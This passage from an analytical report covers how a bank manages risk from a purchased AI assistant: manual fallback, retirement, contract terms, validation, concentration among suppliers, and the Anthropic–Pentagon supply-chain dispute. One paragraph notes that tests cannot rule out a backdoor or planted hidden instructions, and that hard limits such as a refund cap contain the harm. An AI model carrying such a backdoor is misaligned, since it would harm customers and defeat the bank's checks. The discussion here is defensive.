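**Fallback.** If a dispute takes 12 minutes by hand, 300 disputes a day take 60 hours, or a full day's work for about eight people. A bank that has cut the team to three can handle about 112 a day, so the backlog grows by about 188 a day. An earlier pinned version would help if an update caused the fault, but not if the supplier's service were down. A second supplier's product would help during an outage, unless it runs on the same underlying model. The bank can test its fallback by switching the assistant off for a day.

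**Retirement.** NIST's reasons for taking a system out of use include the end of its lifetime, risks above the organisation's tolerance, and problems the organisation lacks the resources to fix. When the bank retires the assistant, it should remove the assistant's access to accounts and refunds and check whether any other system depends on its output. NIST also recommends preserving material for legal and regulatory review. A bank that used the model through an interface can't keep a copy, so if a customer sues two years later, the bank can't rerun the decision on the old version. It can rely only on what it recorded at the time, such as the inputs, instructions, model version and answer.

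### Contract terms that replace missing information

Contract terms can make up for some of what the bank can't see, but the bank's chances of getting each term depend a lot on how big the bank is.

| Term | What it makes up for | Prospects for a small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The bank can't see an update coming | Fair for public notices, poor for a negotiated period |
| Support for pinned versions | The bank has no file to compare | Good where the supplier offers them to everyone, but it sets the end date |
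| Incident reports | The bank can't see failures at other customers | Fair for public reports after the event, uncertain for prompt private ones |
| Audit rights | The bank can't inspect the supplier's tests and controls | Poor, though an existing audit report or certificate may be available |
| Exit | The bank may be unable to move its data or replace the product quickly | Mixed, since the bank can prepare for some of it alone |

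The best evidence on bargaining power is the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), which it wrote with three other trade groups. It draws on a roundtable of banks, technology companies (including Anthropic), and current and former regulators. Banks often couldn't get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they wanted from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. Smaller and mid-sized banks had the most trouble. The participants spoke anonymously, and the report has no figures on how often banks obtained each term. The trade groups have an interest in the conclusion, since they don't want examiners to criticise banks for failing to get information that suppliers won't provide.

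Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that regulators see a similar problem with the companies that run banks' basic account and payment software, which sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The OCC had already asked small banks about these core providers' contract terms, fees and the difficulty of switching in its *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025). The OCC also asked how it could help the banks share information about suppliers' performance and terms, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025).

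A small buyer will therefore mostly get what a supplier gives all its customers, such as public model versions. OpenAI, for example, offered its March and June 2023 models under separate names to users of its paid interface. Public notices can come late. Anthropic's notice about its 2025 faults came more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. If the bank can negotiate a notice period, the length should depend on how long the bank needs for testing. Two weeks of silent running, a week of marking and a week to fix problems would require at least 28 days.

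Banks told the roundtable that they gain some leverage by pointing suppliers to specific passages in the regulators' 2023 guidance on third parties. They may soon lose that leverage, as the regulators proposed a shorter replacement in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal leaves out the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and monitoring. It would also let banks skip extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers. Comments are due by 16 December 2026, a month later than first planned, according to Newsroom America.

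The trade groups had asked the agencies in May to keep the detail, an unusual request from an industry that has to follow the guidance. They also complained that examiners treat the 2023 guidance as a checklist and demand the same work for trivial suppliers as for essential ones. The agencies' proposal addresses this complaint, but a small bank might well prefer a long list it can show to a supplier, provided examiners don't apply all of it to every purchase.

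Small buyers can also pool their efforts. The proposal recognises that banks may join a consortium to manage third-party risk. The law firm Clark Hill describes a planned standards body, with seed funding expected from the FDIC, that would offer suppliers voluntary certification. The trade groups want a standard questionnaire so that each supplier can answer the common questions once. These arrangements could replace much of the duplicated paperwork, but a certificate can't show a bank how often a model makes errors on that bank's card disputes.

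The bank can make some preparations for exit without the supplier's agreement. It can keep its test cases, instructions and logs on its own systems, and run the test set on a rival model once a year. If the rival does reasonably well, the bank also has a more credible threat to leave.

### Can a deployer validate what it cannot inspect?

Some people who work on model risk doubt that a bank can validate a purchased language model at all. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, argues that validating such tools before deployment is "nearly impossible" because their behaviour changes afterwards, their inputs shift and users keep finding new uses for them. The trade groups say that even a well-meaning supplier may not be able to fully explain its model.

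This is a good argument against treating validation as a single event, but a less convincing one that the bank can't learn whether the model works. The Michigan researchers found the faults of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, which didn't require seeing the formula. Pinning the version also removes one source of change, and a narrow permitted use limits how far staff can extend the tool to other tasks.

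Outside tests can't rule out behaviour they never trigger, such as a backdoor or a very rare error. The bank can limit some of these harms with controls that work whatever the model does. The 100-dollar cap, for example, holds even if somebody has planted hidden instructions in the model. The trade groups call such measures "circuit breakers" and want examiners to give them more weight than extensive pre-deployment documentation. Their argument is persuasive for failures that a bank can detect and reverse, but much weaker for a wrong rejection that nobody appeals, because that error never triggers the control.

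In the example, the bank can justify automatic refunds more easily than automatic rejections. If it can neither measure nor cap the harm from a use, it may be sensible not to buy the model for that use. The trade groups say that when a supplier won't answer questions, banks should be allowed to use other sources of information, add controls or accept some remaining risk. That is reasonable for the bank, but the customer bears part of that risk without having had a say in accepting it.

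### Dependence on a few suppliers

Even if every bank followed all these steps, the banking system could still be fragile, because nearly all banks rely on a handful of cloud companies and model developers. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1 percent chance that their assistant fails on a given day. On average, one assistant fails per day, whether or not the banks share a supplier. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more assistants fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the banks use one model and their assistants fail only when it does, all 100 fail together about once every 100 days. A bank could not detect the difference from its own error rate, because its assistant would fail on about 1 percent of days in either case.

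Customers can suffer from the same overlap. If three lenders each wrongly reject 5 percent of good applicants, and their errors are independent, about one good applicant in 8,000 is rejected by all three. If the lenders use the same score and cut-off, they all reject the same one in 20, and those applicants gain nothing by applying to another of the three.

SR 26-2 partly addresses this by asking banks to consider aggregate risk, including risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods. A bank could search its inventory for every product that runs on the same underlying model, provided the inventory records that model as well as the vendor. But the search would cover only that bank. The trade groups argue that a bank's duty should extend only to suppliers it has contracts with, since it may have no legal right even to see a supplier's contract with a subcontractor. If regulators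 accept that, they will have to examine the shared suppliers directly.

The Bank Service Company Act gives regulators some power to examine companies that provide services to banks. The trade groups suggest that banks report suppliers who refuse to cooperate, and that regulators use the reports to decide whom to examine. They don't recommend relying on the law immediately, because examiners are short of capacity and it isn't clear which technology companies the law covers. There are few suppliers, so examining them is more manageable than making more than 4,000 banking organisations question each one.

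Relying on a few developers has other advantages. A developer with thousands of customers can spot a rare fault sooner and fix it once for everybody, and few banks could afford to train a comparable model. Buying from several suppliers also requires more contracts and tests. For a small bank, rehearsing a manual fallback may be a better use of money than buying a second model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

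A supplier and its customer can also disagree about how the model may be used. In the best-known case, Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's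 speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern about influence applies to any customer that depends on a supplier to run or update its model. The supplier of the bank's assistant could change the model's behaviour, forbid a use or withdraw the service. But Anthropic openly stated the limits it wanted, and a customer can plan for a restriction in a contract far more easily than for an unannounced change. A customer that downloads a model's weights is free of the supplier's continuing control but no longer gets the supplier's fixes.

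The case also shows that a government could restrict a bank's supplier over a dispute that doesn't involve the bank, a risk the bank's tests can't measure. If the bank then had to stop using the model, it would need its fallback even though the assistant was working properly.
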